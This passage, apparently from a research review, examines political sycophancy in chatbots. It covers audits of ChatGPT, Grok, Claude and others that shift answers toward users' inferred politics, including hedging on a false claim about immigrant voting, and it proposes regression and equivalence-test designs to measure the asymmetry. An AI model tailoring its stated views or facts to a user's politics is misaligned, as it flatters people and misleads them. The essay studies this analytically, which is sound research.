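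The audit found such a pattern on one question. When the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a clear "no" in about 60 to 70 percent of its answers to the populist conservative, compared with over 85 percent for the centrist and liberal personas. Grok's rate was about 75 percent for liberals and 65 percent for the populist. ChatGPT's rate was at least 15 points lower for the populist than for the centrist, but it could have risen by less than 15 points for liberals because it was already above 85 percent for the centrist.

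The softer answers usually weren't false. ChatGPT typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. The coding is also somewhat unclear, since the researchers count "no evidence" as a clear denial but "no credible evidence of widespread fraud" as hedging.

ChatGPT showed no such pattern on the other two factual questions. It almost always denied that vaccines do more harm than good, regardless of the user's politics, and fewer than 10 percent of its answers about global warming mentioned natural causes. Grok's answers varied slightly more. The climate question is the better test of inference, because the users had already argued about elections and vaccines but not about climate. ChatGPT may still have inferred their politics, since Bisbee and colleagues point out that the strong scientific consensus may have left it little room to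 adapt its answers.

As with Timoneda's climate question, a chatbot that refuses to endorse a false claim agrees less with the people who believe it, which can look like bias against them. Rejecting one side's claims more often is evidence of political bias only if the two sides' claims are equally well supported.

The audit can't show whether the chatbots soften facts for liberals too, because the accurate answers about elections and vaccines were the ones the liberal personas favored. Testing that would require false claims that are popular on the left.

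### What ChatGPT remembers about a user

Chatbots can also carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT's memory feature selects which details to save, and if it saves one side's views more readily, ChatGPT could be better at recognizing users on that side. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* reports this problem in an attempt to teach ChatGPT-4o the views of a Democratic and a Republican persona through conversation.

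ChatGPT saved the Democratic persona's support for legal abortion to memory after eight messages, then its views on diversity programs and gun control at the first attempt. It saved nothing after 11 messages from the Republican persona in favor of gun rights. It then saved that persona's opposition to abortion after five messages, and its support for gun rights at once. But ChatGPT argued against the persona's views on diversity programs and vaccination, and had not saved them after 20 messages on diversity programs and 10 on vaccination. It saved them only when the researchers explicitly told it to.

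The researchers used one account for each persona and improvised the conversations, so chance or wording may explain the difference. If the difference is real, ChatGPT would have less information about its conservative users and might match their opinions less in later conversations for that reason alone.

The study also measured how many distinct words ChatGPT's answers to eight questions had in common. ChatGPT answered the questions twice for each persona, once using its memory and once using custom instructions, which users write themselves. Answers given without a persona shared 31 to 32 percent of their words with those for the Democratic persona and 25 to 26 percent with those for the Republican one. This fits a left-leaning default, but the measure is noisy. The two sets of answers for the Republican persona shared only 23 percent of their words with each other, less than either shared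 with the answers given without a persona.

### Evidence from real users

To see whether their results held outside simulations, Bisbee and colleagues analyzed 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored users' and ChatGPT's wording from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), using 60 pairs of terms such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant". When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average.

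This analysis assumes the same rate of matching for both sides, so it can't show whether ChatGPT matched one side more. The only sign of a difference is that ChatGPT answered mostly conservative wording with mostly liberal wording in a handful of conversations, but never did the reverse. That is weak evidence, and a model can repeat a user's term without inferring anything about their politics.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested inference more directly. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 each. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude Sonnet 4 explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, once with the student's conversation history and once without. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation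 matched their political views.

Both models also guessed each student's politics from the history. Seventy-one percent of the students said GPT-4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate, and 45 percent said the same of Claude's.

Adding the history did not by itself bring the explanations significantly closer to the students' views. They came closer only when the model had guessed those views correctly. Each additional point of accuracy, on a scale from −2 to +2, was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher for Claude and 0.12 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini. Compared with no guess, a very accurate guess was associated with a rating about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.25 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini.

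Some of this may come from students who gave high ratings to everything, because the regression doesn't account for them separately. But Jain and colleagues also found that the change in a student's ratings tended to be more positive when the guess was more accurate, which generous rating alone wouldn't explain.

The researchers compared liberals only with a combined group of 11 conservatives and 10 moderates. Among students who weren't men, adding the history raised liberals' ratings by 0.315 points less than other students' for Claude and 0.031 points less for GPT-4.1 Mini. Neither difference is statistically significant, and both estimates use only 11 liberals and 8 others, because the regression estimates the difference among men separately. The 95 percent intervals run from about −0.79 to +0.16 for Claude and from −0.38 to +0.32 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

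The models' guesses weren't significantly more accurate for either group, but the standard errors were almost 0.6 points on a five-point scale, so the study could easily have missed a large difference.

With so few students, the study had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in matching only if the difference was at least 0.7 points for Claude or 0.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Both differences are larger than the whole effect of a very accurate guess. To detect a difference of 0.2 points for Claude, a similar study would need more than 400 participants.

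## Evidence from outside the United States

Most of the experiments on shifts used American labels. "Conservative Republican" refers to one party, and a model might react more to what it has learned about that party than to the user being right-leaning. If the asymmetry follows the left-right divide in general, it should also appear when the user names no American party and the questions concern another country.

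### Left and right in Brazil

Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, came closest to testing this. They gave 21 models 112 statements in Portuguese about Brazilian politics, made up of 56 pairs of one left-leaning and one right-leaning claim. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and the researchers kept a pair only if three judge models agreed on which claim was left-leaning and which was right-leaning. They then chose eight of the remaining pairs for each of seven topics, including welfare, security and the economy.

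Each model rated its agreement with one statement at a time on a scale from −2 to +2, first with no information about the user and then after being told in a system prompt that the user identified with the political left or right. This wording names no party and avoids the ambiguous phrase "As a".

For each pair, the researchers subtracted the model's agreement with the left-leaning statement from its agreement with the right-leaning one. The average of these differences can range from −4 (left) to +4 (right). By default, 20 of the 21 models scored below zero, some only slightly, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored above zero. When the user leaned left or right, every model moved toward the user's side, and most scored above zero for the right-leaning user.

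Most models also moved substantially further for the right-leaning user. For GPT-5 nano and Gemma 3 27B, the rightward shift exceeded the leftward one by more than a full point. An American party label is therefore not necessary to produce the asymmetry. (The models may still understand "left" and "right" in a partly American way, and the judges that classified the statements could share that understanding.)

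The paper's discussion section seems to conflict with this, because it describes the pull to the right as nearly the same size as the pull to the left. It may be describing where the answers ended up. If the answers given to left-leaning and right-leaning users were about equally far from zero, the models would have moved further for right-leaning users but ended up agreeing with both sides about equally.

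Soares and colleagues warn that the asymmetry could come from how the statements are worded. Suppose a model has no political lean, but the right-leaning statements are worded more harshly. The model agrees with the left-leaning statements (+1) and is neutral on the right-leaning ones (0), so its default score is −1. If it gives each user the most favorable answers possible, its score falls 3 points to −4 for the left-leaning user and rises 5 points to +4 for the right-leaning user. Unbalanced statements would therefore create both the left-leaning default and the larger rightward shift. The researchers reviewed the pairs for similar tone and length but concede that this doesn't guarantee balance.

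Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the exceptions. Both moved farther toward the left than toward the right. Proportional accommodation predicts this for Grok, which started on the right, but can't explain it for Gemini, which started on the left. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, the same Gemini model had moved about five times as far for the conservative as for the progressive, so the direction of the asymmetry isn't a fixed property of a model. Grok and Gemini also wrote some of the candidate statements, which complicates the results. The researchers checked whether models that wrote statements agreed with the statements unusually often, but not whether those models' shifts were unusual.

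Llama 3.1 8B shifted least of all the models, but that doesn't necessarily show independence, because it agreed with more than 90 percent of statements in every condition. A model that agrees with both statements in a pair scores close to zero whoever is asking.

In *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, an article from the agency that funded the study, La Banca (2026) reports that the tailored answers omit facts that conflict with the user's view. The experiment can't show that, because the models answered only by choosing one of five levels of agreement.

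### Six parties instead of two

Researchers can compare only two shifts in a model's answers if they test one left-leaning and one right-leaning user. They can compare more in a country with several parties, because each party is a different distance from the model's default. If accommodation is proportional, the shifts should grow steadily with distance, whichever side a party is on.

GermanPartiesQA, a benchmark that Batzner and colleagues released in 2024 and published at a conference in 2025, makes this comparison possible. Its statements come from the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice tool in which parties answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", so researchers know the user's presumed view on each statement. An identical answer scores 1, an opposite answer scores 0, and a neutral answer paired with a definite one scores 0.5. A respondent that always chose "neutral" would average at least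 0.5 with every party.

The study tested six models, all now superseded: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Cohere's Command and Command R+. By default, they agreed with the Greens 59 to 74 percent of the time and with the far-right AfD 37 to 44 percent of the time. Later evidence also points to a left-leaning default. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) used the 38 statements for Germany's 2025 federal election and found that models agreed with left-wing parties more than 75 percent of the time on average.

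Batzner and colleagues reported results by party leader only for GPT-3.5. The user claimed to be a party's leader in the "I am" prompts, and the model played the leader in the "You are" prompts. The table shows how often the answers agreed with the leader's own party, in percent, and the gains in percentage points:

| Leader's party | Default | With "I am" | Gain with "I am" | Share of gap closed | Gain with "You are" |
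|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8 | 69.2 | 10.3 | 25% | 6.6 |
| Greens | 63.5 | 73.0 | 9.5 | 26% | 6.5 |
| SPD (center-left) | 61.6 | 66.3 | 4.7 | 12% | 5.1 |
| FDP (economically liberal) | 53.3 | 62.0 | 8.7 | 19% | 7.7 |
| CDU/CSU (conservative) | 54.7 | 63.4 | 8.7 | 19% | 13.1 |
| AfD (far right) | 43.3 | 54.6 | 11.3 | 20% | 12.7 |

When the user claimed to be the leader, a party's distance from the default explained some of the differences in gains. The AfD was furthest from the default and gained the most. But the Greens were closest and gained twice as much as the SPD, which was almost as close. Predicting that every party's gap shrinks by 20 percent is off by 3.0 points for the SPD and by at most 2.2 for the others. Predicting the average gain of 8.9 points for every party is off by 4.2 for the SPD and 2.4 for the AfD. The proportional prediction fits slightly better, but six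 parties are too few to establish that gains depend on distance.

The choice of parties can reverse the result. If the FDP is counted as right-leaning, the left-leaning and right-leaning parties form nine pairs. With "I am", the right-leaning party gained more in five pairs and the left-leaning party in four. The AfD's gain was 2.4 times as large as the SPD's, but the Left gained more than the CDU/CSU.

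With "You are", the right-leaning party gained more in all nine pairs. Right-leaning parties gained an average of 11.2 points and left-leaning ones 6.1, compared with 9.6 and 8.2 when the user claimed to be the leader. The overall averages for the two prompts were nearly equal, but the gap between the sides was much larger with "You are". In this model, playing a role produced most of the asymmetry. That supports the suspicion that American experiments overstate the asymmetry if models read "As a conservative Republican" as a role. It also fits *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, in which right-authoritarian personas moved models more reliably than left-libertarian ones.

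GPT-3.5 also seems to have responded more to whether a leader was on the left or right than to the leader's specific party. With the "I am" prompt, its answers to the SPD and Left leaders agreed more with the Greens than with the leader's own party. Its answers to the AfD leader agreed with the CDU/CSU and the FDP about 63 percent of the time each, but with the AfD only 54.6 percent. The model apparently gave a far-right politician the answers of a more moderate right-winger. If it had simply copied some of the AfD's positions, its agreement with the AfD would have risen much more relative to the other two parties.

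Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues (2024), in *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, also found that AfD personas influenced models more strongly, and warned that this could amplify extremist views. In the GermanPartiesQA results, however, agreement with the AfD leader rose the most but still ended up the lowest, only a few points above what answering "neutral" to every question would have produced.

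The prompts named real politicians and gave their gender, birth year and education. Each party was represented by only one leader, such as Friedrich Merz for the CDU/CSU, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the party from the effect of what the model had learned about that leader. Random variation is a smaller concern because ten repetitions gave nearly the same scores.

### American labels in Britain and Australia

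POLI-SHIFT, the dataset behind the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, covers 23 combinations of topic and country, 15 of them British or Australian. In one part of the study, the researchers asked the same question in each side's preferred terms. A British question about military aid to Ukraine, for example, referred either to Russia's "unprovoked invasion" or to its "special military operation".

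On the six topics that all three countries share, these changes in terminology had almost the same effect in each country. On a five-point scale, multiple-choice answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.91 points in Australia, 0.95 in Britain and 0.97 in the United States. For written answers, the average difference ranged from 0.55 to 0.58. These figures measure the total distance between the two versions, so they don't show whether one side's wording had the larger effect.

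The biographies give separate results for each side, and most models moved further for liberals. But the regression combines all three countries, so a larger shift toward conservatives in the United States might not show up in the average. If each combination of topic and country had equal weight, an asymmetry of +0.10 points in the United States and about −0.41 elsewhere would produce the overall asymmetry of −0.23. Terminology had similar effects across countries, which makes such a split less likely but doesn't rule it out.

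The study's biographies also used the American labels "liberal" and "conservative" in every country, including Australia, where the Liberal Party is the main center-right party. A model that assumed an Australian liberal supported that party might shift in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. That would reduce the measured liberal shift, so this misreading can't explain why the liberal shift was usually the larger one.

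The two models that moved further for conservatives, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, did so by only about 0.1 points. The published confidence intervals are too narrow because they were calculated as if hundreds of thousands of answers were independent, although the same questions and biographies recur throughout. Correcting for this repetition increased the standard errors of the ideology effects by a factor of 8 to 19, so both exceptions could easily be due to chance. The overall effect of ideology remained significant in every model.

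### Comparing the countries

When models are asked local questions in the local language in Brazil and Germany, their default answers again usually lean left, and the answers shift toward the user's side when the prompt describes the user's politics. The shift also appears across the combined American, British and Australian questions. Neither the lean nor the shift depends on the words "Democrat" and "Republican".

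The larger shift toward right-leaning users recurs less consistently. It appeared in most models in Brazil and reversed in most models in POLI-SHIFT. In Germany, when the prompt described the user, it depended on the choice of parties. The results conflict even for a single model, Gemma 3 27B, which moved over a point further for right-leaning users in Brazil, on a scale 8 points long, but 0.33 points further for liberals in POLI-SHIFT, on a scale 4 points long. The reversal could be due to the baseline in the POLI-SHIFT regression, which was a user labeled neutral instead of no user information, but the questions, the language or the labels could also explain it.

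Countries can't be ranked by the size of these asymmetries, even after every scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, because the endpoints mean different things. In Brazil, the right-hand end means strong agreement with every right-leaning statement and strong disagreement with every left-leaning one, a combination that probably few right-leaning Brazilians would express. In Germany, 100 percent means matching one party's official answers exactly. A shift of a tenth of the scale therefore covers a different share of the distance to the user's actual view in each country. Only the German study recorded what that view was supposed to be.

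## Study designs that separate asymmetry from the default position

Two hypothetical models answer a question for users at −1 and +1 on a left-right scale. Model A has a default of −0.5 and closes 40 percent of the gap between its default and either user's position. Model B has a default of 0 and closes 20 percent of the gap for the left-leaning user but 60 percent for the right-leaning one. Both models move 0.2 to the left for the first user and 0.6 to the right for the second. A study that reported only these shifts would show the same result for both models, even though only Model B closes a larger share of the gap for one user than for the other.

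Dividing each shift by the distance between the default and the user tells them apart:

| | Distance to left user | Leftward shift | Fraction closed | Distance to right user | Rightward shift | Fraction closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% |

Dividing the model's shift by its distance from the user requires placing each user on the same scale as the model's answers, and a wrong placement can change the conclusion. If the users are actually at −2 and +2, Model A closes 13 percent of the gap on the left (0.2/1.5) and 24 percent on the right (0.6/2.5), so it no longer looks even-handed. Model B closes 10 and 30 percent, still a ratio of one to three, because its default is midway between the users. But if the progressive is at −1 and the conservative at +3, Model B closes 20 percent of both gaps.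 The calculation also assumes that a step of 0.5 represents the same change in opinion everywhere on the scale.

Researchers could take the users' positions from a survey, such as Republicans' average answer to each question. The fraction then measures how far the model moves toward what real conservatives think. They could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to predict this user's answers. With those predictions as the users' positions, the fraction measures how closely the model follows its own predictions about the user.

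### Building the experiment

A good experiment would use several neutral prompts, because any error in the default counts twice in the shift asymmetry. One prompt could say nothing about the user, another could describe the user as an ordinary citizen, and a third as someone with no political leaning. If the asymmetry has the same sign with every neutral prompt, the choice of prompt probably doesn't explain it.

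Experiments that describe the user at length also need a neutral text of similar length for comparison. Bućan and colleagues ran this comparison on DeepSeek, one of the seven models they tested. A 228-word persona without political content moved its answers by 3.9 points on scales from 0 to 100, while four extreme political personas moved them by an average of 37.8 points. Prompt length therefore explains little of the change in DeepSeek's answers.

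The left-leaning and right-leaning cues should also be equally strong, which is harder to arrange. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) used cues that can at least be counted. They put political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers into the prompt, then asked the model a new question. The more examples they included, from one to nine, the further the model's answers shifted.

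Equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equally strong cues, though. On abortion, one of their questions asks whether it should remain legal at every stage of pregnancy, and its counterpart asks whether there should be restrictions after the first trimester. The left-wing answers (yes to the first, no to the second) are much further from the middle than the right-wing ones. A model that moved further left after these examples might simply have received a stronger cue. To check, researchers could show people only the cue, have them guess the user's answers to the test questions, and adjust the cues until the guesses were equally far from the center on both sides.

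Agreement should be the left-wing answer to half of the test questions and the right-wing answer to the other half. Suppose a left-wing cue moves a model's politics to the left by s and also makes it more likely to say yes by y. The measured leftward shift is s + y on questions where yes is the left-wing answer and s − y on questions where yes is the right-wing answer, so the average of the two is s.

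When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the meaning of their 200 questions, most of the models shifted more than before, but in the opposite direction to the one expected. Only the Gemma and GPT-5 models kept their original behavior. A change in the other models' readiness to say yes could explain the direction of the shift, but not its larger size. The researchers suspect that these models recognized the type of questionnaire from their training data.

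The questions should also be balanced by how extreme each side's answer is. For every question on which the typical Democrat is far left of the midpoint, there should be one on which the typical Republican is equally far right of it. Researchers should use the same method to write prompts for both sides. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) suggests that prompts written by a language model draw more hedged answers than prompts built from a template, and hedged answers are harder to place on a scale.

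Researchers should have each kind of user state each position, as in the Argument mode of the debate experiment. A progressive and a conservative who both say they want stricter gun laws are equally far from the model's default on that question. If the model moves further for one of them, distance can't be the reason. A model may also react to the oddness of some combinations of user and position, so researchers should compare common combinations with rare ones.

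Every model should answer each question many times in each condition, always in a new conversation. For models that don't reveal their probabilities, Bianchi and colleagues estimated the chance that the model would say yes from ten answers. If the true chance is 50 percent, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of 16 percentage points. This error hardly matters in an average over 200 questions, but it makes the default position on any single question very uncertain.

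If the models write free text, the people or models that score it shouldn't know who the user was. This means removing phrases such as "as a conservative, you may feel" before scoring. Researchers should also check how much the choice of judge matters. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three language models as judges, all of which they also tested. Estimates from a single judge differed from the median of the three by an average of 0.09 points on a five-point scale. That was small compared with the wording effects they found, but it would be a serious error when measuring an asymmetry of 0.1.

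Researchers should choose their baseline and scale before collecting data, since either choice can change the result. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, including that politically loaded terms would have larger effects in free text than in multiple choice. The opposite was true for nine of the ten models.

### Questions on which the model starts on the right

Most models lean left on average, but few do so on every question. The exceptions allow a test of whether an asymmetry comes from distance or from the user's side. The table applies the rules of Models A and B to three questions with different defaults, again for users at −1 and +1:

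| Default on the question | Rule A, rightward | Rule A, leftward | Rule B, rightward | Rule B, leftward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| +0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under Rule A, the asymmetry reverses when the model's default position is right of center. Under Rule B, it shrinks as the default moves right and disappears at +0.5, where the model's stronger tendency to move toward right-leaning users exactly offsets the shorter distance to their position. Equal shifts on a question where the model starts on the right would therefore be evidence that it favors right-leaning users.

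Comparing shifts at equal distances from the default makes this clearer. The right-leaning user on the last question and the left-leaning user on the first are both 0.5 away. Rule A gives a shift of 0.2 for both users, while Rule B gives 0.3 for the right-leaning user and 0.1 for the left-leaning user. At a distance of 1.5, Rule A gives 0.6 for both, and Rule B gives 0.9 and 0.3. The two shifts should be equal if only distance matters, but the rightward shift should stay larger if the user's side matters.

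The comparison uses different questions for the two users, so the topics could differ too. If a model leans right by default only on policing, the result might reflect how it treats policing, so the test needs several topics on each side. *Templated or fully synthetic?* found that GPT-5.4 mini favored different sides on different topics and that its own stance on a topic limited how far it followed the user. Such a model would suit the test, but the six topics in that study are too few.

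Regression to the mean can also bias the result. Some questions will appear to have a right-of-center default only by chance, and their leftward shifts will look too large. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the questions with one set of neutral answers and measuring shifts from another.

Törnberg and Schimmel already have suitable data. Each of their models started closer to Republicans on about 115 to 150 of the 500 partisan questions. They plot every question's starting point against its position after each cue, but don't report separate results for these questions. The overall shares imply that the progressive cue moved roughly half or more of them to the Democratic side, as a distance effect would predict. However, a question that starts near the dividing line can cross it after a small shift, so the shares can't replace a comparison at equal distances.

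### A regression with distance and side

A regression can use all the questions instead of only those that happen to match in distance. For each question and user, let "shift" be the movement toward the user and "distance" the gap between the default and the user's view. Let "side" be 0 for a left-leaning user and 1 for a right-leaning one:

shift = b₀ + b₁ × distance + b₂ × side + b₃ × (distance × side)

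- b₀ is the movement toward a left-leaning user whose view already matches the default. Proportional accommodation predicts zero.
- b₁ is the extra movement toward a left-leaning user for each unit of distance. If b₀ is zero, it is the fraction of the gap that the model closes.
- b₂ is the additional movement toward a right-leaning user at a distance of zero.
- b₃ is the difference between the two sides in the effect of distance.

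For Model A, b₁ is 0.4 and the other coefficients are zero. For Model B, b₁ is 0.2 and b₃ is 0.4. A model that moved by the same amount for everyone would have a positive b₀, and its other coefficients would be zero.

At a given distance, the model moves b₂ + b₃ × distance further for the right-leaning user than for the left-leaning user. b₂ alone isn't very informative because it is the difference at a distance of zero, where there are few users. If researchers first subtract the average distance from every distance, b₂ becomes the difference at the average distance.

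The regression works only if left-leaning and right-leaning users overlap in their distance from the model's default position. If every default were left of center and the users stood at −1 and +1, all left-leaning users would be less than 1 away and all right-leaning users more than 1 away. The regression would then have to extrapolate to estimate how the model treats a nearby conservative or a distant progressive. This is another reason to include questions on which the model's default is right of center.

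Elbouanani and colleagues come closest to this analysis. Their logistic regression includes the initial distance between the language model and the user, and the user's political orientation, but not the interaction between them, so it estimates a single effect of distance for users of every orientation. Adding the interaction would show whether the advantage of Left users changes with initial distance.

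*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) draws a similar contrast for social media replies that people write with a language model's help. It predicts that a reply's slant will depend on the politics of the original post rather than on the distance between the poster and the replier, and reports that replies shift toward the post. This shift is evidence of matching, but not of stronger matching for one side.

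### Errors in the default

The regression uses the default to calculate both the shift and the distance, so mathematical coupling affects it too. If the default is measured 0.1 too far left, the rightward shift and the distance to the right-leaning user both come out 0.1 too large, as if the model had closed all of that extra distance.

How much this distorts the result depends on reliability, the share of the variation in measured defaults that is real. If reliability is r and the model truly closes a fraction w of each gap, the regression estimates:

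estimated fraction = r × w + (1 − r)

Using separate answers to calculate the shift and the distance removes the second term. The estimate is then r × w, which is lower than w but keeps the correct ratio between the two sides. Dividing the estimate by r corrects this, and the correlation between two independent sets of neutral answers estimates r.

The table shows the results when reliability is 0.8. In its last column, Model A's default varies between questions around an average of −0.5, and "false advantage" means how much further the even-handed model appears to move for right-leaning users at equal distance:

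| How researchers measure the default | Model B, fraction for left users | Model B, fraction for right users | Model A, false advantage for right users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without error | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Same answers for shift and distance | 0.36 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Separate answers | 0.16 | 0.48 | +0.08 |
| Separate answers, divided by reliability | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |

Using the same answers twice hides much of Model B's asymmetry and makes Model A seem to favor the left. Using separate answers without a correction makes Model A seem to favor the right, because the regression underestimates the effect of distance and attributes some of the larger shift toward distant right-leaning users to their being right-leaning.

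Repeating the same neutral prompt measures only chance variation in the answers. In Törnberg and Schimmel's data, the distance from Democrats had an average standard deviation of 0.020 across repeated default answers to the same question, whereas a different neutral prompt changed GPT-5's average by much more. The two sets of neutral answers should therefore come from differently worded prompts.

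### Questions and models as random effects

The regression above treats answers as numbers with equal steps between them. An ordinal logistic model avoids this assumption for answers such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". It treats each answer as reflecting a position on a continuous scale and estimates the cutoffs between adjacent options. With only two options, it is the same as ordinary logistic regression. Effects in both cases are in log-odds rather than percentage points.

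In a mixed version, the underlying position for a given question, language model and kind of user is a sum:

position = overall average + question's own level + language model's own level + average effect of the cue + question's own response to the cue + language model's own response to the cue

The terms for individual questions and language models are random effects, which means the analysis treats the tested questions and models as samples from larger groups and estimates how much those groups vary. It can also estimate whether questions with a more left-leaning default show larger rightward shifts. It treats the neutral answers as imperfect measurements of an underlying default, so random error in them is less likely to distort this relationship. The analysis needs several answers to each question in each condition to separate that error from real differences between questions.

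*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) prompted language models to act as left-leaning or right-leaning social media users and rate posts from 1 to 5. Its regression, like Törnberg and Schimmel's, gives each model its own starting level but assumes that the prompt affects all models equally. Because models respond to the prompt differently, this assumption makes the result look too certain.

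The number of language models in such a study limits how well its results generalize to other models. Törnberg and Schimmel first collected one answer per question and condition from each of six models. The standard error of the average shift asymmetry, calculated from the differences between the models, was 0.025. With four answers per question and condition, it was 0.030. The additional answers did not make the estimate more precise because most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between the models. Halving the standard error would take about 24 models.

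Even 24 models might not provide 24 independent pieces of evidence. Bućan and colleagues compared which questions had the largest shifts in answers in each of their seven models. The average correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 across the four kinds of extreme persona. Similar defaults and similar training may both explain some of this. An analysis could include a further random effect for the developer, because models from the same company are probably the most alike.

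Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the same 62 propositions across conversations, so they treated each proposition as one unit when calculating uncertainty. They also used a bootstrap that repeatedly reversed the signs of the errors for randomly chosen propositions and recalculated the result. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning users remained significant. Their regression gives each combination of tested model and user model a fixed level, so it supports conclusions about the four tested models rather than about models in general.

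Testing a single model is enough for many purposes. A company that wants to know whether its own model treats both sides equally needs many questions and several baselines, but not a sample of other models.

### Evidence that there is no meaningful asymmetry

A test that finds no significant difference between the sides doesn't show that they are equal, because the study may have been too small. Researchers can instead run an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest asymmetry they would consider unimportant, and then test whether the data rule out a larger one in each direction. At the usual 5 percent level, both tests succeed when the 90 percent confidence interval for the asymmetry lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

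Elbouanani and colleagues' training experiment shows the difference between the two kinds of test. After training on Grokipedia, neither of their models had a significant gap between Left and Right users. Converting the published 95 percent intervals to 90 percent ones gives:

| Model | Left–Right gap in adoption | 90% interval | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +0.1 points | −0.8 to +1.0 | Yes |
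| Qwen3-8B | −1.2 points | −3.1 to +0.7 | No |

Neither result is statistically significant, but only the one for Qwen3-32B supports the claim that the remaining gap is smaller than 2 points. The researchers didn't set a margin, so 2 points is only an example. Passing an equivalence test also doesn't show why the gap is small, since a model that rejected almost every argument would pass.

Uncertainty about the default limits how small an equivalence margin can sensibly be. On the 30 most partisan questions, replacing Törnberg and Schimmel's default prompt with the ordinary American changed the shift asymmetry by 0.07, so a margin of 0.03 on those questions would be smaller than the effect of choosing a different neutral user. One solution is to require equivalence from every reasonable baseline.

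A study also needs enough models to estimate the average asymmetry precisely. With six models that varied as much as Törnberg and Schimmel's, the 90 percent interval around an average of zero would run from −0.06 to +0.06. A study would need about 50 such models to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the average is within 0.03 of zero, assuming the true average is zero. An average near zero could also result from some models favoring the left and others favoring the right, so researchers should test each model separately as well.

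### What existing data could answer

No published study appears to have regressed shifts on distance, side and their interaction, or to have tested an asymmetry in shifts against a margin set in advance. The item-level test on right-of-center defaults also seems not to have been run. Several teams, however, have collected much of the necessary data:

| Study | What its data could test | Main obstacle |
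|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and Schimmel | Whether the asymmetry reverses on questions where a model starts on the right, with one answer for the distance and three for the shift | All four default answers come from the same prompt |
| Bućan and colleagues | Whether shifts are equal at equal distance, with ten answers per question | The personas are instructions to the model |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | Whether liberals still get the larger shift when measured from answers without a biography | The liberal and conservative labels may differ in strength |
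| Fu and colleagues | How shifts change across nine kinds of user at different distances | Someone has to place the nine groups and each model's default on one scale |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Whether left-wing and right-wing examples have equal effects, using questions worded both ways | They compared left with right directly, so they need a neutral condition |

*Political Plasticity* lacks a default condition, but one would be easy to add. In earlier experiments, Bianchi and colleagues used non-political examples, such as whether people should remove their shoes when entering a home. A prompt with only those examples would have the same format as the political prompts and could serve as the default.

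Bućan and colleagues' data also allow a direct comparison of left-wing and right-wing personas at equal distance from the model's default position. By default, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose the neutral option in 81.6 percent of its answers. On questions where it always chose neutral, it started exactly in the middle. If distance alone determined how far its answers shifted, equally strong left-wing and right-wing personas would shift them equally. This prediction assumes that "neutral" is the model's position. If the model chose it to avoid answering, the distance to each persona is unknown.

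A new experiment is needed to use cues that are equally strong on both sides, and to measure shifts from several baselines while keeping each side's stated opinions the same. The existing data can't provide either.
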